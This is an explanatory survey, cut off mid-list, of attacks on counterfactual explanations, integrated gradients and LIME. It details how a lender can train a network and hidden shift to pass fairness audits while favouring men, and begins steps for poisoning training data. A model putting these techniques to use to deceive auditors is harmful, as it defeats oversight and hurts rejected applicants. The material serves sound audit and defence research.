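# Attacks on counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients and LIME

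## Three ways to explain a model, and who might attack them

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a film review, into an output, such as a probability of repayment or the label "positive". Many models use millions of learned numbers to do this, and a person who read those numbers would learn almost nothing about why one application failed. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain one prediction at a time without changing the model. Developers use them to find faults, auditors to look for discrimination, and people who receive a decision may use them to learn what they could do about it.

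Three widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions date from 2016 and 2017. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of an input for which the model gives the desired outcome. Integrated gradients and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) each produce an attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature or word contributed to a prediction. Researchers have since published attacks on all three that change the model's predictions little or not at all.

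The methods need different kinds of access to the model. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, calls a method white-box if it uses the model's internal parameters and black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs. Integrated gradients is white-box and LIME is black-box. Counterfactual searches can be either.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations during a debate over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation. Its standard example is an applicant whose bank refuses a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. The applicant learns something to act on without anyone having to describe the inside of the model.

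Finding such a statement is a minimisation problem. For a yes-or-no decision, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, write the quantity to minimise as

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, x′ is a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's probability of the desired outcome and d is a distance. The squared term is large while the model still refuses, and the distance grows as the candidate moves away from the real person. The number λ sets how much one counts against the other. The original version by Wachter and colleagues has a general target y′ in place of 1, so it also covers models that predict a quantity. They solve for x′, raise λ and solve again, until the model's output is close enough to the target.

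Suppose a bank grants a loan if 2 × income − debt is at least 5. An applicant with income 3 and debt 2 reaches 4. Raising income by 0.5 brings the total to 5, and so does cutting debt by 1. If distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, the first option is at distance 0.5 and the second at distance 1, so the counterfactual explanation is an income of 3.5 with the debt unchanged.

A search that follows slopes needs a smooth curve instead of the hard rule, and the curve makes the role of λ visible. If the probability of approval follows the logistic curve that passes through 0.5 where the total is 5, the applicant starts at about 0.27. Leaving income unchanged gives a loss of 0.53λ, and raising it by 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25λ + 0.5. With λ = 1, leaving income unchanged gives the lower loss (0.53 against 0.75), so the applicant remains refused. With λ = 4, raising income gives the lower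 loss (1.5 against about 2.1).

A good deal depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes, with a weight for each feature:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between people's values and the median value. Dividing by it makes changes count for less in features that vary a lot in the data. If the deviation is 0.5 for income and 2 for debt, raising income by 0.5 in the loan example now has a distance of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and cutting debt by 1 has a distance of 1 / 2 = 0.5, so the advice changes to cutting debt. The Manhattan distance also tends to change few features, which makes advice easier to follow. With the squared Euclidean distance and no weights, the smallest change that reaches the threshold would be to raise income by 0.4 and cut debt by 0.2.

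Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small but real network that predicted first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They looked for changes that would bring the predicted grade to the average. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. The counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9 when they used unweighted squared distance and restricted race to its two codes. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual still changed the student's race, but the grade average was a much more sensible 3.4 and the exam score was 33.4.

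The counterfactual changes this student's race, which is evidence that the network's treatment of the student depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged cannot show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Anyone using counterfactuals in an audit faces this limit even when the model was not designed to mislead.

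Recourse is the set of changes that a counterfactual explanation recommends to a person, and the cost of recourse is the distance between the input and its counterfactual. In the loan example, with plain distance, this cost is 0.5. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is an ad hoc stand-in for effort, since the effort a real person would need is hard to compute.

Many counterfactual methods search by gradient descent, changing the input in small steps that lower the objective. With a neural network, the objective can have several local minima, so the result depends on where the search starts. Wachter and colleagues restart from random points and keep the best result, though the other minima can serve as alternative advice. They also note that the calculation closely resembles the one behind adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a classifier give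 a wrong label. Those images seem to lie just outside the range of real images. A useful counterfactual must therefore be possible as well as close to the original input, since being close doesn't guarantee that it is possible.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as one feature changes. Scoring features by their gradients at the input fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output.

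Their remedy is to collect gradients along the way. The method starts from a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image, and follows the straight line from there to the real input. Writing b for the baseline and F for the model's output, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input.

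For F = x₁ · x₂ at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the path passes through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which is 3α on the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x₁ a score of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ equals x₁, which is 2α on the path and averages 1. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives x₂ a score of 3 as well.

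The two scores add up to 6, which is F(2, 3) − F(0, 0). For any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But completeness fixes only the total. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the same function at the same input gives scores of 2 and 3, which sum to 6 − 1 = 5 but are no longer equal.

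Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly what completeness requires. In the example above, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives each feature 3.15 with 20 steps, which is 5% too high, and 3.06 with 50 steps.

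The paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only single-path attribution method that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and prove new results that single the method out under different sets of conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues also described an alternative that averages over many paths. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the alternative splits it evenly. They called the choice between those answers somewhat subjective.

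Text needs an extra step because one word can't change gradually into another. Language models first turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change smoothly. The software scores every number in the embedding and adds up the scores for each word. If a word's embedding had only two numbers, with scores of 0.4 and −0.1, the word's score would be 0.3.

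Computing integrated gradients for text involves choices that the final explanation doesn't show. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, and acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid input. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the padding token, a filler symbol for empty positions, and approximates the integral in 50 steps. When a word has been split into pieces, it gives the word the score with the largest magnitude, because averaging would dilute scores of opposite sign. If the two halves of a word score 0.5 and −0.2, the word gets 0.5 rather than the average of 0.15.

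### LIME

LIME needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier by querying the model on altered copies of an input and fitting a simple linear model to the answers. For text, an altered copy is the original with some words missing. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random number of words to keep, then choose those words at random, and repeat this many times.
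2. Record the model's output f(z) for every altered copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on how far two texts share their words. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g, with a coefficient for each word, that makes the weighted error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible while using no more than K words.

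The coefficients of g are the explanation. K limits how many words it includes, because a reader would learn little from a list of several hundred. Ribeiro and colleagues select the K words with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those words by least squares.

Suppose a review reads "very good". The model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive, which changes to 0.3 without "good", 0.8 without "very" and 0.2 without either. LIME can match all four outputs with a constant of 0.2, a weight of 0.6 for "good" and a weight of 0.1 for "very". Because the fit is perfect, the distances don't affect these weights.

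The outputs of real models rarely add up so neatly. Suppose the output with neither word were 0.4 instead of 0.2. No linear model would then match all four outputs, and with the copies weighted equally, the best fit would give 0.5 to "good" and zero to "very". The output for the actual review is still 0.9, and the outputs for both one-word versions are also unchanged. Changing only the output for an empty review, which no customer would submit, has removed "very" from the explanation. Inputs unlike any the model receives in use are called off-data inputs, and LIME depends on them heavily.

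A two-word text has only four versions, but a twenty-word text has more than a million, so LIME can only sample them. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a large random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They report that explaining one prediction of an image network took around ten minutes. Sinha and colleagues later used 500 samples in their experiments on text.

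Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case that shows LIME's appeal. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. But LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Auditors hope to use explanations to find flaws like this one, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

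An auditor who relies on that service also relies on the method's assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes some. For example, integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline and path, and LIME depends on how it alters copies of the input. They recommend publishing these choices along with the scores.

### The attackers

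Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort attacks mainly by whether they change the data, the model or both. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish changes to the input, to the model and to the whole system, and treat changes to the training data as an indirect way to change the model. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, puts changes to the training data in a separate class. For the three methods here, it helps to start with who could make the changes.

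| Attacker | Can see | Can change | Has to preserve | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner facing an auditor | The model and its data, and often the explanation method the auditor will use | The model's parameters, or the entire model | Accuracy, or the predictions themselves, on ordinary inputs | Approval for a biased model |
| Outsider supplying training data | Some or all of the training data | The examples the model learns from | A data set that still looks usable | Costlier or misleading advice |
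| Person supplying the input | The input, plus the model's outputs or gradients | A few words, or pixel values within a small limit | The predicted label | An explanation that points to the wrong features |

The model owner is the strongest of these attackers. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) imagine an owner who wants to use a biased classifier for bail, parole or credit. (SHAP is a relative of LIME that takes its weights from game theory.) Regulators and customers can query the classifier, run an explanation method on it and refuse approval if they detect bias. In the 2021 paper by Slack and colleagues, the auditor compares the average cost of recourse (how much rejected applicants must change to be approved) for a protected group, such as women, with the average for everyone else, and passes the model if the gap is below a threshold. The owner wants to pass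 and still offer the favoured group an easier route to approval. Model manipulation is an attack in which the owner trains or alters the model so that its explanations mislead.

How much the owner can manipulate the explanations depends on what else the auditor checks. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish between requiring the altered model to be about as accurate as an honest one and requiring it to give the same predictions, mistakes included. Two yes-or-no models that are each right on 90% of cases can disagree on as many as 20% of them if their errors fall on different people. A result obtained under the accuracy condition is therefore weaker evidence that explanations can change while decisions stay the same.

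The methods also differ in the access they require. An auditor can run LIME by querying the model, but integrated gradients requires gradients, so the owner must either hand over the model's parameters or run the method in-house and report the scores. An owner who runs it in-house also controls the explanation software, and could falsify its output without training the model in any special way.

An outsider who supplies training data cannot change the finished model directly, but can poison the data by adding or altering examples. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) studies an attacker who adds new examples to raise the cost of recourse, and mentions hiding attributes as another possible aim. In the loan example, suppose poisoned data moves the bank's threshold from 5 to 6. The applicant with income 3 and debt 2 is refused either way, but the smallest change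 that would get the loan approved doubles from 0.5 to 1. Applicants whose totals lie between 5 and 6 would lose their loans, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep that group small.

The person who supplies the input has the least power over the model and the narrowest goal. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) define the task for images as finding the change δ that makes the explanation of x + δ differ as much as possible from the explanation of x, without changing any pixel by more than ε or altering the predicted label. In their example, a doctor uses a model's explanation to decide where to take a biopsy. A tampered scan could still get the correct label "malignant" while the explanation highlighted healthy tissue. For text, the attacker replaces a few words with near-synonyms instead of making small changes to pixels. Both are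 forms of input manipulation, and a check on predictions alone would miss them because the label stays the same.

### Measuring a change in an explanation

The natural way to measure an attack on a counterfactual explanation is to compare how much a person must change to achieve recourse before and after the attack. Attributions are long lists of numbers, so comparing them requires a summary measure. Ghorbani and colleagues use two, and much of the later work uses the same ones.

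Rank correlation, in the version due to Charles Spearman, compares the order in which two explanations place the features. When there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two lists. Identical orders give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. With four words, swapping the top two makes Σd² = 2 and the correlation 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

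Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. It ignores lower-ranked features, which suits readers who look only at the few brightest pixels or words. It can disagree with rank correlation. Swapping the first and second of four words gives a rank correlation of 0.8 and leaves the top-2 overlap at 1. Swapping the second and third gives the same correlation but lowers the overlap to one half.

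How the scores are calculated affects how large an attack appears. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values of the scores, so a pixel that turns from strong evidence for a label into equally strong evidence against it keeps its rank. Sinha and colleagues set negative correlations to zero before averaging. Two sentences with correlations of 0.8 and −0.4 then average 0.4 instead of 0.2, which makes the attack look milder. Their overlap measure uses the top half of the words in each sentence rather than a fixed number.

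A low correlation can occur without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, which compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Any edit to the input can also be expected to change the explanation somewhat. As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues therefore moved each pixel up or down by ε at random and compared the resulting change in the explanation with the change their attack produced. If random edits of the same size lower the correlation from 1 to 0.7 and an attack lowers it to 0.6, the attacker's skill accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.4 drop.

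## Models trained to hide unequal counterfactual advice

Slack and colleagues showed how a lender could pass an audit of the average cost of recourse, meaning how much rejected applicants must change to be approved, and still give rejected men easier advice than rejected women. The lender trains a network together with a small shift δ, a fixed list of amounts to add to an applicant's features. When the auditor runs a standard counterfactual search on the real applications, the recommended changes are about the same size on average for men and women. Later the lender adds δ to each man's data before running the same search, which then recommends much smaller changes. In one illustration, the shift changes a man's age by half a year.

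The network and the search software stay the same throughout. Only the data that go into the search differ, and only for one group.

### Training the network and the shift together

The training has five aims:

1. Starting from the real data, the search should find about the same average cost for both groups.
2. Starting from the shifted data, it should find a much lower cost for the favoured group.
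3. The shift should be small.
4. The network should remain accurate.
5. The network should already approve the shifted data x + δ, so that a search starting there has little distance to cover.

The first two aims depend on the results of counterfactual searches, which are slow to compute, so the training has two stages. The first leaves the searches out. It adjusts both δ and the network's parameters θ to minimise

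L(θ) + average of (f(x + δ) − 1)² + average of d(x, x + δ)

where L is the ordinary classification loss and the averages run over rejected members of the favoured group. The second stage keeps δ fixed and continues to train the network, now minimising

L(θ) + C(favoured, with δ) + (C(protected) − C(favoured))²

Each C is an average cost of recourse. The middle term rewards low-cost recourse after the shift, and the squared term penalises any gap an auditor would see. The shifted cost must also stay below the protected group's cost. Slack and colleagues ran the first stage for 10,000 steps and the second for only 15.

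Gradient descent needs to know how each cost changes when a parameter of the network changes. That is awkward here, because the cost comes out of a search that itself takes 1,000 steps or more, and the owner may not have access to its code. Slack and colleagues get around this with implicit differentiation. They assume that the search stops where the slope of its objective G is zero. If a small change in θ tilts the objective, the stopping point must move just far enough to make the slope zero again. For one feature and one parameter, this gives

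dx′/dθ = −(∂²G/∂θ∂x′) / (∂²G/∂x′²)

The numerator is the rate at which the slope changes with the parameter, and the denominator is the rate at which the slope changes as the counterfactual moves.

Suppose an applicant is at 0, the model is f(x′) = θx′ and the search minimises (θx′ − 1)² + x′². With θ = 2, the slope of this objective is zero at x′ = 0.4, which is the counterfactual. The numerator is 1.2 and the denominator is 10, so the derivative of the counterfactual with respect to θ is −0.12. Raising θ to 2.1 should therefore move the counterfactual to about 0.388, and repeating the minimisation with θ = 2.1 gives the same answer.

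With many features, the denominator becomes a matrix of second derivatives, which the software has to invert. The owner needs the search's objective and final answer but not its intermediate steps. If the search stops before the slope reaches zero, the formula is only approximate.

### What the attack achieved

Slack and colleagues used two data sets. Communities and Crime describes places in the United States by 99 numerical features, and the model predicts whether a place has a high risk of violent crime. Low risk is the desired outcome, and the protected group is majority-Black communities. German Credit describes loan applicants by 27 features, 7 of which the counterfactual search could change. Its protected group is women. The networks had four layers of 200 units each.

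Slack and colleagues trained a separate network against each of four search methods. The first is the method of Wachter and colleagues. The second, a "sparse" variant of it, instead measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes and their squares. The third, Prototypes, also pulls the counterfactual towards the nearest approved example. The fourth, DiCE, returns several different counterfactuals, and they kept the closest of four.

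| Data and search method | Cost, protected group | Cost, favoured group | Favoured group after δ | Published cut | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1-fold | 0.80 |
| Communities and Crime, sparse | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3-fold | 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime, Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6-fold | 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5-fold | 1.73 |
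| German Credit, sparse | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0-fold | 2.50 |
| German Credit, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0-fold | 0.09 |

The 20-fold cut is an outlier, since the published cuts in the other seven cases range from 1.8-fold to 4.5-fold. Two of those seven cases are missing from the table above because their figures are inconsistent. For Prototypes on German Credit, the paper lists costs of 10.51 and 13.98 for the two groups, which differ by 3.47, but it reports a gap of 0.06. The figures for Wachter's method on German Credit are also inconsistent. Slack and colleagues suggest that the attack did better on Communities and Crime because its 99 features give the attack more room than German Credit's 7, and that Wachter's method was the easiest to attack because its objective is the simplest.

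The 20-fold cut in cost is smaller when measured against an honestly trained network. On Communities and Crime with Wachter's method, the honest network gave average costs of 22.70 and 19.11 for the two groups. The shifted cost of 1.76 is about an 11-fold cut from 19.11. The manipulated network narrowed the gap between groups from 3.59 to 0.37 but raised the cost an auditor would measure for both. An auditor with an honest model for comparison might question the higher costs, though the fairness test measures only the gap. Adding δ to the honest network's inputs raised the cost slightly, from 19.11 to 21.39, so the training must be what makes δ work.

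The DiCE network would pass an audit only if the auditor's threshold allowed its gap of 6.99, which is about 14% of the protected group's recourse cost. The normally trained network's gap was much larger, at 24.41.

Accuracy changed little. On the Communities and Crime test cases, the honest network was right 81.2% of the time and the four manipulated ones 77.9% to 81.1%. On German Credit, the honest network was right 71.1% of the time and the manipulated ones 69.0% to 72.0%. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a shorter workshop paper that also covers their attack on LIME, gives the same costs for Communities and Crime but puts all four manipulated networks within 1% of the honest network's accuracy. In the full paper, accuracy is about three points lower than the honest network's for the sparse method and two points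 lower for Prototypes. Neither paper reports how often the honest and manipulated networks agreed on individual cases, so the attack is shown to meet only the weaker of the two conditions an auditor might set, similar overall accuracy.

The attack also worked on the larger Adult data set of about 33,000 people, where it cut the cost of DiCE's counterfactuals 2.1-fold. When the search on German Credit could change categories as well as numbers, the attack cut the cost 1.5-fold for DiCE and 2.3-fold for Prototypes. When the shift δ also changed categories, the attack on Prototypes failed, and the favoured group's cost rose slightly. Checking for unrealistic advice would have been little help to an auditor, because Slack and colleagues found that the counterfactuals produced after adding δ lay closer to real examples with the desired outcome than the honest network's did.

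### How small the shift is

Slack and colleagues scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, and the size of δ is the sum of its absolute changes. On Communities and Crime with Wachter's method, δ totals 0.80 over 99 features, an average of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per feature, which few people would notice in the data.

The largest shift, 2.50 on German Credit with the sparse method, averages 0.36 standard deviations for each of the seven features. If applicants' ages had a standard deviation of ten years, that would mean changing a man's age by more than three and a half years. The shift is also large compared with the advice it produces, which has an average cost of 4.12. Much of that cost may be δ itself, since the fifth training aim rewards a network for approving x + δ outright. If a network fully met this aim, the advice would be to make the shift itself.

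With DiCE on the same data, δ totals only 0.09 but still halves the cost, from 6.81 to 3.38. The shift covers very little of the distance, so its effect must come from sending the search to a different counterfactual.

In practice the lender would also have to hide the shift. Because δ is the same for every man, an inspector who had both the original applications and the search's input data could find it by subtracting one from the other.

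### Why the search misses the cheap advice

A made-up loan model shows how such a small shift can matter. An applicant asks for a ten-year loan and is refused. As the loan gets shorter, the probability of approval rises slowly and reaches the threshold at 5 years. As it gets longer, the probability falls until 10.1 years, then rises steeply to the threshold at 10.4 years. A search that starts at 10 years and follows the slope upward moves toward shorter loans and stops at 5, which is 5 years from the original request. A search that starts at 10.2 years is past the low point, so it moves toward longer loans and stops at 10.4, only 0.4 years from the original request.

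The 10.4-year loan was available to the applicant all along, because whether the model approves an input depends only on that input, not on where the search began. The same holds for the trained networks. Let c be the counterfactual that the search finds from x + δ. The network approves c, and Slack and colleagues measure its distance from the real data x, so c is also a valid counterfactual for x at exactly the distance they report. If the search always found the nearest approved input, starting from x would return either c or something closer.

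The favoured group's true average cost on Communities and Crime was therefore at most 1.76, but the auditor's search with Wachter's method reported 35.31, at least 20 times the true figure. Slack and colleagues trace the attack to local minima in the search and call for explanation methods with optimality guarantees.

The argument requires that the shift change only features that the search may change. If the lender alters a man's age and the search treats age as fixed, the advice will describe a man of a slightly different age. The real applicant could follow it exactly and still be refused.

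Slack and colleagues do not report the protected group's cost after adding δ, so it is unclear what gap between the groups an exact search would have found. Nothing in the training objective stops the shift from working for the protected group too. If it did work, and both groups' true costs were near 1.76, an exact audit would correctly find that the model offers them equal recourse. The discrimination would then lie in the lender's decision to use the shift only for men, which no test of the model could reveal. If the protected group's true cost was still close to 35.68, an exact audit would find a gap of about 34, and the lender would fail the audit.

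### Defences and their price

If the attack relies on where the search starts, moving the start should weaken it. Slack and colleagues tested this with Wachter's method on Communities and Crime, training a new manipulated network against each version. Starting from the average of the positively classified data did little to weaken the attack, leaving a 16.9-fold cut. A random start left a 4.3-fold cut, and starting from the applicant's own data with random noise added left only a 1.2-fold cut.

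The noisy start also reduced the size of the recommended changes that the auditor would measure, from about 35 for both groups to 11.7 and 10.3. This would be expected if the usual search was missing advice that required smaller changes.

Adding noise to the start of a search cannot change a network's predictions, so it does not reduce the accuracy of an honest owner's model. The loss of accuracy that Slack and colleagues attribute to noise occurred in a network trained to beat the noisy search, which was right on only 75.3% of test cases, compared with 80.9% for the original attack. Other manipulated networks did not show this loss. Against the sparse method and Prototypes on the same data, they kept accuracies of about 80%, while noise left cuts of 1.04 and 0.82 (a value below 1 means that the shift made the advice more demanding). The main drawback of noise is that two people with identical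 data can get different advice.

All these tests ran the counterfactual search from a single starting point. Searching from several random points, as Wachter and colleagues did, should be harder to fool, because only one search needs to find the closer counterfactuals that the model was trained to hide.

An auditor can also let the search change fewer features. Slack and colleagues removed ten features at a time, chosen at random, until 59 of the 99 were left, and trained new networks at each stage. The attack lost its ability to produce advice that required only small changes, with little effect on accuracy. However, applicants may lose options they could have used.

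Their third suggestion is to use a smaller network. A network with a quarter of the parameters allowed a much smaller cut, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Larger networks made the attack stronger. A dishonest owner has no reason to choose a smaller model, so a regulator would have to impose the limit and accept lower accuracy in honest models too.

Later work on training has a similar limitation. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the training objective so that a model's counterfactuals become plausible and possible to act on. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) examines when advice amounts to an adversarial example, and finds that more accurate models gave less advice of this kind. Training on adversarial examples also reduced it slightly. These methods may improve the advice when a model's owner wants it to be good, but an owner trying to deceive an auditor will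 not use them.

### Searches that guarantee the nearest counterfactual

Methods with optimality guarantees existed before the attack. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, developed one for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, such a network is a linear formula. The method represents each unit's state with a yes-or-no variable and uses a mixed-integer solver, a program for optimisation problems with both whole-number and continuous unknowns. The solver can rule out large groups of on-off patterns at once by proving that they contain no closer counterfactual.

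In their main tests, on networks with two layers of 10 units, the solver found closer counterfactuals than DiCE and took less time. DiCE also found no counterfactual for 2 of the 500 people tested on the Adult data. *CONFEX* (2025) states more generally that a mixed-integer solver returns a valid and optimal counterfactual whenever one exists, while gradient search may return a worse one or none.

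The networks in the attack were much larger. Twenty ReLU units have about a million on-off patterns, and 800 have more than 10²⁴⁰. Slack and colleagues also used tanh units, whose output follows a curve. A solver of this kind would have to approximate the curve with straight pieces, and its guarantee would cover only the approximation. Larger networks can cause problems even with ReLU units. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested deeper networks on criminal-justice data, two versions of their method that should in theory always find a counterfactual did so for an average of 99.1% and 93.7% of people, because of numerical errors. Nobody appears to have run an exact solver on a network trained with this attack.

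There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that exact search will become easy for every model. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed the known results and found that computing the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for most types of model, so almost certainly no algorithm stays fast on all large cases. Single decision trees are an exception, as are monotonic models, in which raising a feature can only push the decision one way. They also proved that for some types of model, even getting within a fixed factor of the best answer is hard.

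NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier to solve exactly for ordinary models. That is less reassuring in an audit, because an owner who is free to design the network could look for one on which exact solvers are slow.

The nearest counterfactual is easier to find for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are widely used for data in tables. These models divide the space of possible inputs into boxes and give every point in a box the same label. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the closest point in any box with the desired label. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) indexes these boxes in advance, so the exact answer for a new applicant can be looked up quickly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the time per query for this kind of method in the range of milliseconds.

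Auditors who do not want to build an index can use an exact solver instead. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compared three kinds on ten data sets and found that constraint programming, which narrows the possible values of each feature step by step, was the most versatile. Slack and colleagues left open whether their attack could work on trees. In its present form, it could not work against an exact search, because such a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. But these solvers require access to the model's structure, so an auditor who can only send queries cannot use them.

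An exact search also limits how much any shift can achieve. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, proved that for two inputs with the same label,

cost(x) ≤ d(x, x + δ) + cost(x + δ)

where cost means the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The reasoning is that one can always walk from x to x + δ and continue from there. It holds for any distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, such as the weighted Manhattan distance. In the example of the ten-year loan, the true cost is 0.4 at 10 years and 0.2 at 10.2 years, so a shift of 0.2 saves exactly 0.2. It cannot turn a true cost of 5 into 0.4.

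This bound applies to the cost of the advice, not its content. Suppose a model approves everyone below 0 or above 10 on some scale. An exact search sends a person at 4.9 down to 0 and a person at 5.1 up to 10, so two nearly identical people receive opposite advice at the same cost. Leofante and Potyka propose giving each person several different counterfactuals, so that similar people see similar lists. An auditor who compares average costs can ignore this problem, but it may matter to an applicant.

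### When the owner does not know the search method

Each manipulated network was trained to fool one particular counterfactual search. Slack and colleagues ask whether it would also fool a different one, but do not test this. Nobody appears to have published such a test since, or an independent replication of the attack. The 2024 survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* repeats their three suggested defences. It also describes newer methods for giving similar people similar advice, most of which favour plausible counterfactuals or return several.

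Auditors could keep their method secret, but Slack and colleagues point out that public agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. Without needing secrecy, auditors could run several methods and keep the valid counterfactual that requires the smallest change from each applicant. They can easily check that the model approves a counterfactual, and each extra method can only bring the smallest change found closer to the true minimum. The model's owner would then have to mislead all the methods at once.

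The choice of search method affects the measured difference in recourse cost between groups even when nobody has trained the model to hide it. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compared three search methods and three types of model on five data sets, producing 3,357 counterfactuals. The difference in cost between groups varied significantly with the search method (p = 0.014). A method that copies the nearest approved person in the training data put the disadvantaged group at a significant further disadvantage, while an evolutionary search that balances several goals brought the gap close to zero. The type of model made no significant difference, but with p = 0.058 and only five data sets, it may well matter too. An auditor's finding of equal costs therefore depends on the search method as well as the model.

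A lender who runs the searches in-house can simply choose among the valid counterfactuals instead of training a special network. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that auditors can rarely detect this, even with full access to the procedure, because results vary so much between settings even without cherry-picking.

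Their example also shows that a lender can hide the role of gender even if it guarantees an optimal counterfactual. A rejected woman has five valid counterfactuals. If the lender promises the one with the fewest changes, it should tell her that she would have been accepted as a man with €3,000 more income. If it sees the list before choosing a criterion, it can choose the smallest scaled distance and tell her instead that she needed €1,000 more income, a permanent job and one more year of age. That counterfactual has a distance of 1.025, against 1.044 for the one that mentions gender. An exact solver would certify either answer as optimal under the matching criterion. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures, which would require the lender to commit to the search method, the distance and the rule for breaking ties before seeing any results.

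## Poisoned training data and small input changes against counterfactuals

A lender that fixes its search method, distance and tie-breaking rule in advance can still give bad advice if someone has tampered with its model's training data. An outsider who supplies training data does not control the training, and so cannot prepare a hidden shift as a dishonest lender could. But the outsider's false examples can make the model stricter in chosen regions of the input space, and applicants refused there must then change more to be approved.

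### Adding refusals where approval begins

Researchers published an attack of this kind in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. It can target one person, a group such as women, or everyone the model refuses. The attacker follows these steps:

1. Compute a close counterfactual for each targeted training example, to estimate how far the example lies from the decision boundary, where refusal turns into approval.
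2. Draw one of these examples at random, with a preference for those near the boundary.
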